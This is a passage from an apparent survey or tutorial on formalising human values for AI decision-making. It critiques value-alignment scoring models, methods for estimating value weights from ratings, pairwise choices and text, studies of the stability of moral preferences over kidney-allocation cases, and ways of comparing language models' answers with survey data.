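The gaps in the middle of the game cancel out, so the alignment is the starting gap minus the final gap, divided by ten. The flat tax has no effect because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion. The progressive tax ranks first, as it did when Sierra and colleagues simulated 20,000 games against a player who chose at random. But inequality grows under all three norms, so the "best aligned" norm is the one under which it grows least.

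The ranking changes with the definition of equality. Sierra and colleagues tried four definitions. Under two, which combine equality with the player's own gain, the three norms tie for a player who always cooperates. Under the last, which counts only the player's own gain, no tax ranks first and the progressive tax last for the same player. That is a strange definition of equality, but the format allows any function to be given any label.

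Even a sensible definition can go wrong when someone turns it into an equation. One of the mixed definitions is supposed to favour the player's own gain only if equality does not fall. Its formula subtracts the other player's proportional gain from the player's own and halves the result. If the totals go from 20 and 10 to 29 and 10, the formula gives +0.16, although the gap has widened from 0.50 to 0.66. The other mixed definition multiplies the player's proportional gain by the equality of the new state. Raising the player from 10 to 20 while the other has 20 scores +0.5, and cutting the player back to 10 scores −0.25. Each cycle adds 0.25, so a norm that raised and cut this player's total for ever would count as aligned with equality. Designers can catch such errors by testing an equation on a few cases where the right answer is obvious.

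The model judges norms by their outcomes. Sierra and colleagues accept that this commits them to commensurable values, though not to any particular way of combining them. The model also assumes that every step is equally likely. If fast driving causes an accident once in a thousand trips, and an accident scores −1 and a safe trip 0, the true average is −0.001, but counting the two outcomes equally gives −0.5. Sierra and colleagues suggest weighting paths by their probability where it is known.

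Finally, the model measures change. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies a version of it to a self-driving car. Always driving slowly keeps the car safe, so nothing changes and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. Driving fast whenever it is safe to do so scores about −0.22. The model correctly ranks driving slowly higher, but it gives a norm that keeps a safe car safe a lower score than one that gets a car out of danger. Alignment scores can therefore compare norms that start from the same state, but they don't measure how safe a system is.

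### A graph from words to checks

Osman and d'Inverno address a different problem, that one word can stand for several standards. Their example is uHelp, an app for asking one's social network for everyday help, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering any. A community supporting older people rejected this because it wanted them to feel free to ask without volunteering. It understood fairness as sharing the work evenly among the volunteers.

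A value taxonomy can hold both meanings. It consists of three things:

- Nodes, which are either labels such as "fairness" or properties that a program can check.
- Arrows from each concept to more specific ones. Following the arrows never leads back to the start, and properties appear only at the ends.
- An importance function, which gives a node a number or leaves it blank. Osman and d'Inverno use a scale from −1 (opposition) to 1 (utmost importance).

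In the uHelp graph, fairness divides into reciprocity and fair treatment. Reciprocity leads to balanced give and take, which has two alternative properties. One compares a person's requests with their offers of help, and the other compares the requests with how many of those offers others accepted. Using the second alone would penalise willing volunteers whom nobody picks. Fair treatment leads to balanced workload, which holds if the distribution of tasks is close enough to equal. Fair treatment also leads to fitting reward for harder tasks, but this has no property yet, so the program cannot take it into account.

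The properties are the groundings, and here too the equation can contradict the verbal description. The printed condition for give and take is that requests divided by offers must exceed 1. People who ask for more than they offer satisfy this condition, but they are the people the single parents wanted to restrain. The condition should require a ratio of at most 1. The same incorrect inequality appears in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024).

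Osman and d'Inverno call the importance numbers coherent if each parent's number is an average of its children's. People seldom supply a number for every node, so an algorithm fills in the rest. Suppose fair treatment has importance 0.5 and balanced workload, one of its two children, has 0.9. The average is 0.5 only if fitting reward has

0.5 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.1.

When several children have no numbers, and neither does anything beneath them, the algorithm divides the remainder equally among those children. If the parent has no number, the algorithm can assign it the average of its children's known numbers. If every number is present but they are inconsistent, the algorithm reports an error and stops.

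The low number for fitting reward in this example is inferred from two other answers and is very sensitive to them. Nobody said that fitting reward hardly matters. If the community had given fair treatment 0.4, fitting reward would come out at −0.1, which means opposition. If a parent were at 1 and one child at 0.8, the other child would come out at 1.2, which is off the scale. A designer who uses this rule should show people the inferred numbers and ask whether they agree.

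Zeros also need care because they can mean either "this meaning does not apply to us" or "this part of fairness is worth nothing to us". The community supporting older people assigns 0 to both give-and-take properties and 0.9 to balanced workload. Averaging up the graph gives reciprocity 0 and fair treatment 0.9, so fairness gets 0.45. Osman and d'Inverno let the concepts above balanced workload inherit its 0.9, but fairness gets 0.9 only if the reciprocity branch is removed before averaging. Removing the branch assumes that its zeros mean "does not apply".

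Averaging can also hide strong views. If fairness has only two children, "balanced workload" and "give and take", and a community rates them +1 and −1, fairness gets 0. The community then looks indifferent to fairness when it has two firm opinions about it. Osman and d'Inverno argue for an average because the order of the children should not matter, children with equal importance should pass that importance on, and raising a child's importance should never lower the parent's. But these conditions do not require the simple mean, since taking the lowest child's number also satisfies all three. That would give −1 here, which describes the community no better, so it is safer to read importance from the properties than from the labels above them.

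To score a community's behaviour, the program multiplies the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, then averages the results. If give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and balanced workload has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. Perfect behaviour would score only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance. Another community's taxonomy might have a maximum score of 0.9, so scores from different taxonomies are not directly comparable.

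### Judgements about acting and not acting

In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) give each person two judgement functions for each value. One rates doing an action from −1 to 1, and the other rates not doing it on the same scale. At a funeral, someone from a Western culture may judge that wearing black promotes respect and that failing to wear it demotes respect. Someone from a culture where mourners wear white also values respect but will judge these actions differently.

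Separate functions for doing an action and not doing it are useful because failing to do something good is not always as bad as doing it is good. Donating a kidney to a stranger might score +1 for beneficence, and not donating 0. Keeping a promise might score only +0.1 for honesty, and breaking it −1. A single score for each action could not represent this difference between generosity and duty.

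The other part of a person's value system is a matrix of preferences between values. Each entry is a number from 0 to 1 that grades how strongly the person prefers one value to another, with 0.5 meaning indifference. For example, someone might prefer environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75. People who don't want to grade their preferences can use 0 and 1, and the matrix can have gaps.

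Lera-Leri and colleagues designed this format for combining many people's value systems, and they give no rule for turning one person's judgements and preferences into a choice. A designer who wants weights could read a grade of 0.75 as a ratio of three to one. But if A beats B by three to one and B beats C by three to one, A must beat C by nine to one, which is a grade of 0.9. If a person enters 0.8 for A over C instead, no set of weights can reproduce all three grades. The definition even permits a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

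Lera-Leri and colleagues try the format on 34 countries in the European Values Study, using two values (religiosity and permissiveness) and two actions (adoption by homosexual couples and divorce). The survey has no questions about not doing these things, so they assume that not doing an action scores exactly the opposite of doing it, which removes the distinction the two functions were meant to capture.

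Lera-Leri and colleagues base their measure of religiosity on the opinions of respondents who say that religion is important in their lives. In Germany these respondents are mildly favourable to divorce, so divorce is scored as promoting religiosity in the German value system, at 0.25. This wrongly equates what religious people accept with what religion as a value supports. The preference matrix has a similar problem. Religion is important to 36 per cent of Germans, so the matrix grades Germany's preference for religiosity over permissiveness at 0.36, but a share of the population does not measure how strongly anyone holds a preference. They offer the exercise only to illustrate their method, but a designer short of data could easily take the same shortcuts.

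### Rankings and a weighted sum

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent each value as a weak order over the options, which requires less from people at the start. A person only has to say which of two train routes is more comfortable, or that they are equally comfortable. The grounding is the set of these orders, and the person's value system is another weak order built from them.

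To calculate with the orders, the model represents each by a function *A* that gives higher numbers to options that rank higher on the value. It then combines them with positive importance weights that add up to 1:

score of option *e* = *w*₁*A*₁(*e*) + *w*₂*A*₂(*e*) + … + *w*ₘ*A*ₘ(*e*)

An option that is better on every value always gets a higher score. But as the hospital treatments example showed, rankings alone do not always determine which option has the higher weighted sum. The missing information comes from fitting the numbers and weights to people's choices.

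The paper's test on real data illustrates the risk of a loose grounding. In a Swiss dataset, 388 travellers each made nine choices between two train routes. The researchers grounded time efficiency in travel time and cost efficiency in price. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains. If it was better on only one of these, which happened in 28 per cent of cases, they let the program determine which route was more comfortable. When the program then searched for a single set of weights for all the travellers, it gave comfort 0.99 and the other two values almost nothing. The researchers suspect that, in the undecided cases, the program fitted "comfort" to whatever people had chosen. A reader who didn't know this could conclude from the weights that Swiss travellers care almost only about comfort.

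The model also assumes that people's preferences are complete, although the same paper says they may not be. Some other formats can leave options unranked. The model further assumes that everyone in the society shares one grounding and differs only in the weights.

The weighted sum also rules out certain compromises. Suppose one route scores 1 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If speed has weight *w* and comfort has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so the third route never has the highest total, though some travellers would surely choose it. The general definition allows other ways of combining the values, but the researchers chose the weighted sum because it is simple and easy to interpret.

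### Four friends choose how to travel

The example of four friends by Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues shows what a shared grounding does. The table gives all the friends' ratings of the private car and of car sharing, with their weights.

| Friend | Car: power, tradition, safety | Sharing: power, tradition, safety | Weights | Car total | Sharing total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
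| 2 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Only Friend 2's choice depends on the weights. Let *w* be this friend's weight on power, with the remaining 1 − *w* split in any way between tradition and safety. The totals are

car: 6*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 3*w*

sharing: 2*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 3*w*

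They are equal when 6*w* = 2, so the car wins once power's weight exceeds one third. Friend 2 gives power a weight of 0.2, so an error of about 0.13 in the estimated weight would reverse the recommendation. This calculation is easy for any weighted sum, and it shows how precisely someone needs to measure the weights.

Friend 3 gives power more weight than anyone else, yet prefers sharing. Friend 2 thinks that sharing a car means giving up control, but Friend 3 rates sharing higher for power, by 6 to 2. If an app learned that both friends had begun to care more about power, it would have to move Friend 2 towards the car and leave Friend 3 where they were.

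Now suppose the designer gives all four friends the same grounding by averaging their ratings. The car gets 4 for power, 3 for tradition and 3.5 for safety. Sharing gets 4, 5 and 4. Sharing is now at least as good on every value, so it wins for everyone, whatever positive weights they give the values. Friend 1 gave the car the top rating on every value, but sharing now scores higher for agreement with their values, by 4.4 to 3.5, so the averaged grounding treats their disagreement about cars as a mistake.

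A shared grounding is reasonable where people can agree on how to measure a value, such as using travel time to measure time efficiency. It is risky for values like power or fairness, because people may disagree about what the word means.

### When a gain makes up for a loss

A weighted sum lets a gain on one value compensate for a loss on another at a fixed rate. Friend 2 gives safety three times the weight of power, so three extra points for power make up for one lost point of safety. The friend never agreed to that exchange, which follows from the designer's decision to multiply each rating by its weight and add the results.

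The uHelp score works in the same way. Suppose the division of work becomes so unequal that satisfaction with balanced workload falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while satisfaction with give and take rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is (0.9 + 0.05) / 2, which is still 0.475, even though a few volunteers may now be doing nearly all the work.

Averages over time have the same effect. In the model by Sierra and colleagues, a norm that leads to one step at −1, the worst possible score, and nine steps at +0.2 averages +0.08, so it counts as aligned with the value.

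People often want a high rating on one value to compensate for a low rating on another. Most travellers, for example, would accept a slightly longer journey for a much lower fare. But a program could instead judge each option by its worst rating. Friend 2's worst rating is 3 for the car and 2 for sharing, so this rule picks the car, although the weighted sum favours sharing. The rule ignores the weights, which makes it too crude for most purposes. A more practical method is to set a minimum rating for each value. The program discards any option that falls below a minimum and applies the weighted sum to the rest.

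Prohibitions are the hardest case. Osman and d'Inverno point out that a property can describe an action as well as its outcome, so a taxonomy can contain the rule that lying is never acceptable. But the rule is not binding if its satisfaction is only one term in a weighted average, because enough success elsewhere can offset a lie.

One remedy is to give forbidden actions a penalty larger than any possible gain. With ratings from 1 to 7 and weights that add up to 1, two options can differ by at most 6 points, so a penalty of 7 outweighs any gain within a single choice. The penalty stops working if the program adds up scores over many choices, because two later gains of 6 points would outweigh it. A more reliable remedy is to remove forbidden actions before scoring the options. The prohibition must then be narrow, because a hospital program that removed every action with some harmful effect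 would rule out most surgery and might have no actions left.

### A checklist for a formalisation

Three questions apply to any of these formats, and a designer can answer them before collecting much data:

1. Is the grounding shared? If it is, look for people like Friend 1, who would reject the ratings themselves and not just the weights.
2. Can a gain on one value always offset a loss on another? If so, work out the rate of exchange in concrete terms, such as minutes of travel for euros, and ask people whether they accept it. Where a scale has a maximum, check also whether there is enough room on it for the gain.
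3. Can the model express a prohibition? If it can, check that the rule for choosing also obeys it.

| Model | Shared grounding? | Does a gain offset a loss? | Prohibitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra and colleagues: preferences between states | No, each person has their own | Yes, if the designer averages the values | A norm can bar an action; a value can only score it −1 |
| Osman and d'Inverno: value taxonomy | Only within the person or community that holds the taxonomy | Yes, in the weighted average | Yes, as a property of an action, but the average can outweigh it |
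| Lera-Leri and colleagues: judgement functions | No, each person has their own | Depends on the choice rule the designer adds | No, −1 is only a very bad score |
| *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*: weak orders | Yes | Yes, at the rate set by the weights and units | No, the designer has to remove forbidden options first |

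## Estimating how much each value matters to a person

A small error in a weight can reverse a recommendation, as Friend 2's choice between the car and sharing showed. Designers can estimate weights by asking people to rate values, rank them or choose between options, or by analysing what people write. These methods differ in how much work they take and in what designers must assume to turn the results into weights.

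### Ratings

Ratings are the quickest method, because people consider one value at a time and can get through a long list in minutes. The main difficulty is that people use the scale differently. Suppose Ana rates security 6, tradition 5 and achievement 4, while Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. A score of 4 then marks the least important of the three values for Ana but the most important for Ben.

The remedy is to subtract each person's mean from their scores, which is called centring, as in the tests of Schwartz's circle. Ana's mean is 5 and Ben's is 3, so both end up with +1 for security, 0 for tradition and −1 for achievement. This assumes that Ana's higher ratings reflect a habit of using the top of the scale. If Ana does care more than Ben about all three values, centring removes a real difference.

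Some centred scores are negative, so they cannot be used directly as weights. A designer could add 2 to each score and divide by the total, which gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Another common method is to take the exponential of each centred score and then divide by the total, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Both methods keep Ana's order, and nothing in her answers favours one over the other. Her ratings also don't refer to amounts, so they cannot show how many extra minutes she would travel to save ten euros.

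### Rankings and best-worst choices

Ranking avoids differences in how people use a rating scale, because everyone fills the same positions. It also yields a lot of information, since ranking Rokeach's 18 terminal values settles the order of 153 pairs. But it takes effort, and people may order the middle of a long list almost at random. Like any ordinal scale, a ranking also doesn't show how much more one value matters than another.

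Best-worst choices make the task easier because people see only a few values at a time, often four, and pick the most and the least important. With four values, those two answers settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. After several sets, a simple score for each value is the number of times the person picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important. The method assumes that a value's importance does not depend on which others appear beside it.

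### Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest question asks a person to choose between two things. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for turning such choices into scores in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength *q* and assumes that the chance of choosing A over B is A's share of their combined strength:

P = *q*(A) / (*q*(A) + *q*(B))

Writing each strength as *q* = e^*s*, where *s* is the option's score, gives

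P = e^*s*(A) / (e^*s*(A) + e^*s*(B))

The chance of choosing B has the same denominator, so dividing one chance by the other leaves

P / (1 − P) = e^(*s*(A) − *s*(B))

and taking logarithms gives

*s*(A) − *s*(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 70 per cent choose A over B, their scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 80 per cent choose B over C, the scores of B and C differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. The scores of A and C must then differ by about 2.23, so the model predicts that 90 per cent will choose A over C. A designer can use that prediction to skip some pairs or to test the model. If only 75 per cent choose A over C, no set of scores fits all three results, and a program will pick the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

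A gap between two scores shows how reliably people choose one option over the other, not how much better they think it is. Nearly everyone would choose the earlier of two otherwise identical trains that arrive a minute apart, so the model would put a large gap between them, although nobody cares much about the minute. If everyone chose the earlier train, the formula would give an infinite gap, so programs usually limit the size of the scores. When A is chosen 70 per cent of the time, the data can come from one person who wavers or from a group in which seven in ten people always choose A, and scores fitted to the whole group may not describe anyone in it.

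Chatbot developers use the same equation. They show people two answers to a prompt, ask which is better, and train a neural network called a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. People's choices may reflect honesty, kindness or a liking for long answers, but the reward model produces a single number that doesn't identify which of these influenced the choice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that learned rewards generally have no explicit link to particular values, and that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

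### Choices between described cases

A conjoint design recovers separate weights by describing each option with several features and varying them. The score becomes a weighted sum of the features, so the Bradley-Terry equation turns into

ln(P / (1 − P)) = *β*₁ × (difference in feature 1) + *β*₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

Suppose a person's choices between kidney patients give a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.5 to each dependent child. A patient who would gain 10 years and has two children scores 2.0, and a patient who would gain 15 years and has none scores 1.5. With a gap of 0.5, we would expect this person to choose the parent about 62 per cent of the time. The weights also imply that one child counts as much as five years of life, a concrete exchange rate that ratings and rankings of abstract values cannot provide.

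Estimating weights this way requires people to judge dozens of invented cases, and any consideration the designer leaves out of the descriptions gets no weight. The weights also apply to features of the cases rather than to values. Someone may favour the patient with more years to gain either out of beneficence or because it seems fair that young people should have a chance to grow old, so a designer still needs a grounding that links years gained to values.

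### Learning groundings and groups from train journeys

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* presents a method that learns groundings and weights together and sorts people into groups with different weights. The method uses two sets of comparisons, one recording which of two options better serves a given value and the other recording which option each person prefers overall. Three measures define success:

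- Coherence is the share of the comparisons about single values that the learned grounding reproduces, averaged over people and values.
- Representativeness is the share of a person's overall choices that their group's value system reproduces, averaged over people.
- Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups' value systems disagree. It is zero if two groups are duplicates.

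The aim is to make conciseness / (1 − representativeness) as large as possible, using only groundings with the highest coherence.

An example in the paper's supplement, adapted here to trains, shows why it helps to learn the groundings and weights together. A fast train scores 1 for speed and 0 for comfort, and a comfortable train scores 0 and 1. A third train lies between them on both values. A traveller likes the fast train best and the third train least. If the third train scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for comfort reproduce this order, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If it scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for comfort, no weights reproduce it, because preferring the fast train to the comfortable one requires more weight on speed than on comfort, and preferring the comfortable train to the third requires the reverse. Both groundings rank the trains identically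 on each value, so they can be told apart only by the traveller's overall choices.

The program searches for a solution in repeated steps:

1. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best fit their choices.
2. It adjusts the groundings and weights to improve the fit and to push similar groups apart. A penalty for errors in the grounding grows whenever coherence falls below the best level so far.
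3. It stores good solutions, randomly changes some of them, for instance by adding or removing a group, and starts again. Without these changes the search tends to get stuck.

For the 388 Swiss travellers, the single set of weights, which gave almost all the weight to comfort, reproduced 80.7 per cent of choices. Using two groups raised this only to 81.5 per cent, and using three raised it to 84.5 per cent. The table gives averages over ten runs with three groups.

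| Main value | Travellers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |

Conciseness was 0.43, so even the two most similar groups disagreed on over two fifths of the choices. The number of groups was partly a matter of judgement. The paper's own ratio was highest with two groups, but the researchers preferred three because the second group had added so little. Adding groups also tends to improve the fit even when the groups aren't real, because the program puts each traveller in the group that best fits their nine choices.

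Facts about the travellers that the program never used give better evidence that the groups are real. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group but only 9 per cent of the whole sample. The cost group had below-average incomes and less access to cars. The researchers also note that shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group as in the whole sample, but they were only 16 per cent of the group's 38 people, or about six shoppers.

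Coherence was perfect in all ten runs, but the program had only relearned the researchers' definitions, because nobody had asked the travellers which route better served each value. When the researchers removed the growing penalty for grounding errors, a single set of weights reproduced 89.5 per cent of choices, and the weights became 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort. The same travellers now seemed to care about all three values, but the grounding for time had become much less accurate. The weights therefore cannot be interpreted without checking the groundings.

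The researchers also trained an ordinary reward model with no named values. It reproduced 96.4 per cent of choices, but these were apparently the choices it had trained on, so memorisation may explain some of this accuracy. Its coherence was around 0.5 or lower for every value, about what guessing would achieve. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* presents the value-based model's lower accuracy as a trade-off for an explanation people can understand. That trade-off may not suit a travel app, but a public authority that has to justify a timetable might well accept it.

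### Weights from what people write

Text is a convenient source because people have often written it already, but software has to judge which values it expresses and how strongly. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several language models rate texts from −10 to 10 on each of Schwartz's values. The models often disagreed even about whether a text supported or opposed a value. Kim and colleagues then had the models rank texts against one another, mostly in pairs, and calculated scores with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings. The average variance between models fell from 12.6 to 2.1, and agreement with human judgements about which of two texts expressed a value more strongly rose from 77 to 84 per cent. The drop in variance may partly reflect how the rankings were rescaled, but that would not explain the better agreement with people.

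Predicting a person's views from their own statements is harder. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, gave language models up to 200 statements based on one person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked them to predict the person's other answers. The best model was right 65 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer worldwide did just as well, and copying the majority answer of the most similar respondents was right 74 per cent of the time. Current models may do better, but comparing any new system with these simple statistical methods is still a useful test.

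### Choices and motives in a Dutch energy survey

In a spring 2020 survey in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options for energy policy, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving it to the market. They could also explain their choices, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 explanations. Four annotators marked the values they found in these explanations. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used the five most frequent values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

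Estimating a ranking from choices alone began with a table of which values were relevant to which options. A value counted as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations of that option mentioned it. Its score for a resident was the total points that resident gave to the options for which it was relevant. In the paper's example, a resident gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness scores 100, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. But cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it would score 100 for every resident, however they divided their points.

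Counting the values in each resident's explanations avoids this problem but ignores the points. Liscio and colleagues therefore tried three ways of combining the two sources:

- If two values tie on the points, the one that the resident mentions ranks higher.
- If a resident explains an option by one value, any unmentioned value that ranks higher on the points no longer counts as relevant to that option for this resident.
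- If explanations of different options imply opposite orders for two values, each value stops counting for the option where the resident mentioned only the other.

If the resident in the example gives leadership as the only reason for the 30 points for leaving things to the market, and nature as the only reason for the 20 points for large-scale generation at a few sites, much of the ranking reverses. Under the second rule, cost-effectiveness no longer counts for either option and falls from 100 to 50. Cooperation also falls to 50, so nature now comes first with 70 and leadership second with 60.

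Liscio and colleagues justify giving explanations priority with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding. On this view, if cost mattered to the resident, the explanation should mention it. But people writing in a small box may leave out what seems obvious. Few would bother to say that public money should be well spent, and under the rule, leaving it out counts as not caring about it.

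To test the methods, two evaluators familiar with the survey read residents' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each resident. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged. The comparisons were probably harder than average, because the researchers selected pairs of values on which the methods disagreed. Where the evaluators agreed, combining all three rules matched their answer 2.64 times as often as using choices alone, and using explanations alone did almost as well. The researchers did not ask the residents themselves, so the test measures how well the methods reproduce the two evaluators' judgments.

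The choice of method made a large difference to the results. Leadership came last in the average ranking based on choices and first in the one based on explanations. Depending on the method, a council might draw opposite conclusions about whether residents wanted it to take charge.

A resident's choices and explanations can conflict because the software misinterpreted the text or because the resident was inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues propose asking the residents with the largest conflicts whether the software interpreted their explanations correctly, then retraining it on their corrections. In a simulation that used annotators' labels in place of residents' replies, choosing residents this way worked no better than choosing them at random, partly because the largest conflicts often belonged to people who had written very little.

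### The same kidney cases, asked again

All these methods assume that people would give roughly the same answers on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

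In one of the repeated pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had a dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. About 53 per cent of answers favoured the first patient. On the four repeated pairs that divided people like this, participants departed from their usual answer 10 to 14 per cent of the time, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent. Someone who answered the same pair 20 times by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer about 40 per cent of the time. On the easy pairs, participants almost never changed their answer.

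Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers, because they took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. They changed most often on pairs where their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for estimating weights, because close cases are the most informative. A preference for a patient who is better in every respect shows almost nothing about how someone trades years of life against dependents.

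Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. This gap probably understates how much more people resemble their past selves than they resemble others, because the models of different people used all their sessions, whereas the models of the same person used only one session each and were therefore less accurate. Even when a fixed rule generated perfectly consistent answers, models from different sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

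A larger study with eight features per patient found similar instability. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people who completed three to five sessions changed, on average, 6 to 20 per cent of their answers to repeated pairs, depending on how difficult the pair was. Neural networks fitted to each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and estimated weights were both unstable than for people who were stable on both counts. The error rate for the unstable group mostly grew over time.

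Pooling everyone's answers does not solve this if the aim is to advise individuals. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also collected choices over two weeks, and its models of individuals predicted better than its models of groups on both datasets.

### How people reason about the cases

Interviews suggest that the weighted sum itself causes some of the trouble. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to explain their choices between kidney patients. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per unit cannot express. One saw a large difference between having children and having none, but refused to distinguish between one child and two. Others thought that time on the waiting list mattered only once it reached the 5 to 10 years that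 patients on dialysis can typically expect to live.

Suppose that, to one person, having any children counts as much as six extra years of life, and a second child adds nothing. A weighted sum might count each child as three years, which is too little for the first child and too much for the second. Asking the person more questions would not correct this error. The importance of a feature could also depend on other features. Two participants counted dependent children only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were.

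Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Many participants said that assigning weights to features best described what they were doing, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

### Noise and changes of mind

Inconsistent answers may just be noise, which statisticians know how to handle. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some inconsistency because it predicts probabilities. If someone chooses patient A 86 per cent of the time, the model estimates a gap of about 1.8 in A's favour, and it correctly predicts that answers will change more often when the gap is small. If the errors are independent, asking more questions will average them out. A designer can also offer an "undecided" option so that people who cannot choose don't have to guess. Language models make poor substitutes for people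 here, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that they rarely expressed indecision even when they could choose to toss a coin. Boerstler and colleagues accept that stability of 80 to 90 per cent is good enough for some purposes, though not for deciding who gets a kidney.

This reply works for slips and for wavering between close options, but not when people change their minds. Suppose a participant chooses A in the first five sessions and B in the next five. Averaging gives A and B equal scores, just as it would for someone who answered at random, although this participant now clearly prefers B. A program that uses the order of the answers can detect the shift and give more weight to recent ones.

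But the order of the answers does not explain why they changed. Many participants in the 404-person study relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a program should follow their later answers. The participants may also have grown tired and stopped reading everything, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Because both explanations fit the same choices, collecting more choices would measure the shift more precisely but would not show which set of weights the person would stand by.

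To find that out, someone has to ask the participants for their reasons. The energy survey suggests that outsiders will often disagree about what those reasons imply, so the participants should also check the interpretation. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people where they gave different answers to the same case. A participant can then say that one answer was a mistake, that they have changed their mind, or that they still cannot decide.

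## Comparing an AI model's values with survey data

Researchers can give a language model the same questionnaires they give to people. They may want to know whose answers the model's own answers resemble, or whether it can answer as a particular population would, such as young women in Iraq. A model may do well on one and badly on the other, so the claim that a model "is aligned with" a country means little unless we know which the researchers tested.

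### From a questionnaire to a distance

A comparison usually takes four steps:

1. Ask the questions. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave ten models 47 questions from the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, each with its answer scale. They asked every question 20 times because models don't always repeat their answers.
2. Record the answers. Wightman, Bied and De Bie used each model's most frequent answer. Other researchers read off the probability that a model gives to each option, which yields a whole distribution from one query.
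3. Convert the answers into scores, if the aim is to measure values and not just agreement. Researchers give each option a number from 0 to 1 and average the questions assigned to a value. For a point on the Inglehart-Welzel map, they use ten questions from the World Values Survey. When Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, told Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer as a typical human, the point fell among the Catholic countries of Europe.
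4. Measure the distance to people's answers.

For the last step, Wightman and colleagues used

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

and averaged the result over questions and people. If a person answers 2 on a six-point question and the model answers 5, their agreement is 0.5. The score never reaches zero, since complete opposites still get 0.17 on a six-point question and 0.25 on a four-point one. Scores from surveys with different answer scales are therefore not comparable.

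### The mean and the spread

Suppose half the people in a country answer 1 to a question about divorce (never justifiable) and half answer 5 (always justifiable).

| | Answer 1 | Answer 3 | Answer 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 0% | 50% | 3.0 | 2.00 | |
| Model A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 3.4 | 1.96 | 0.40 |

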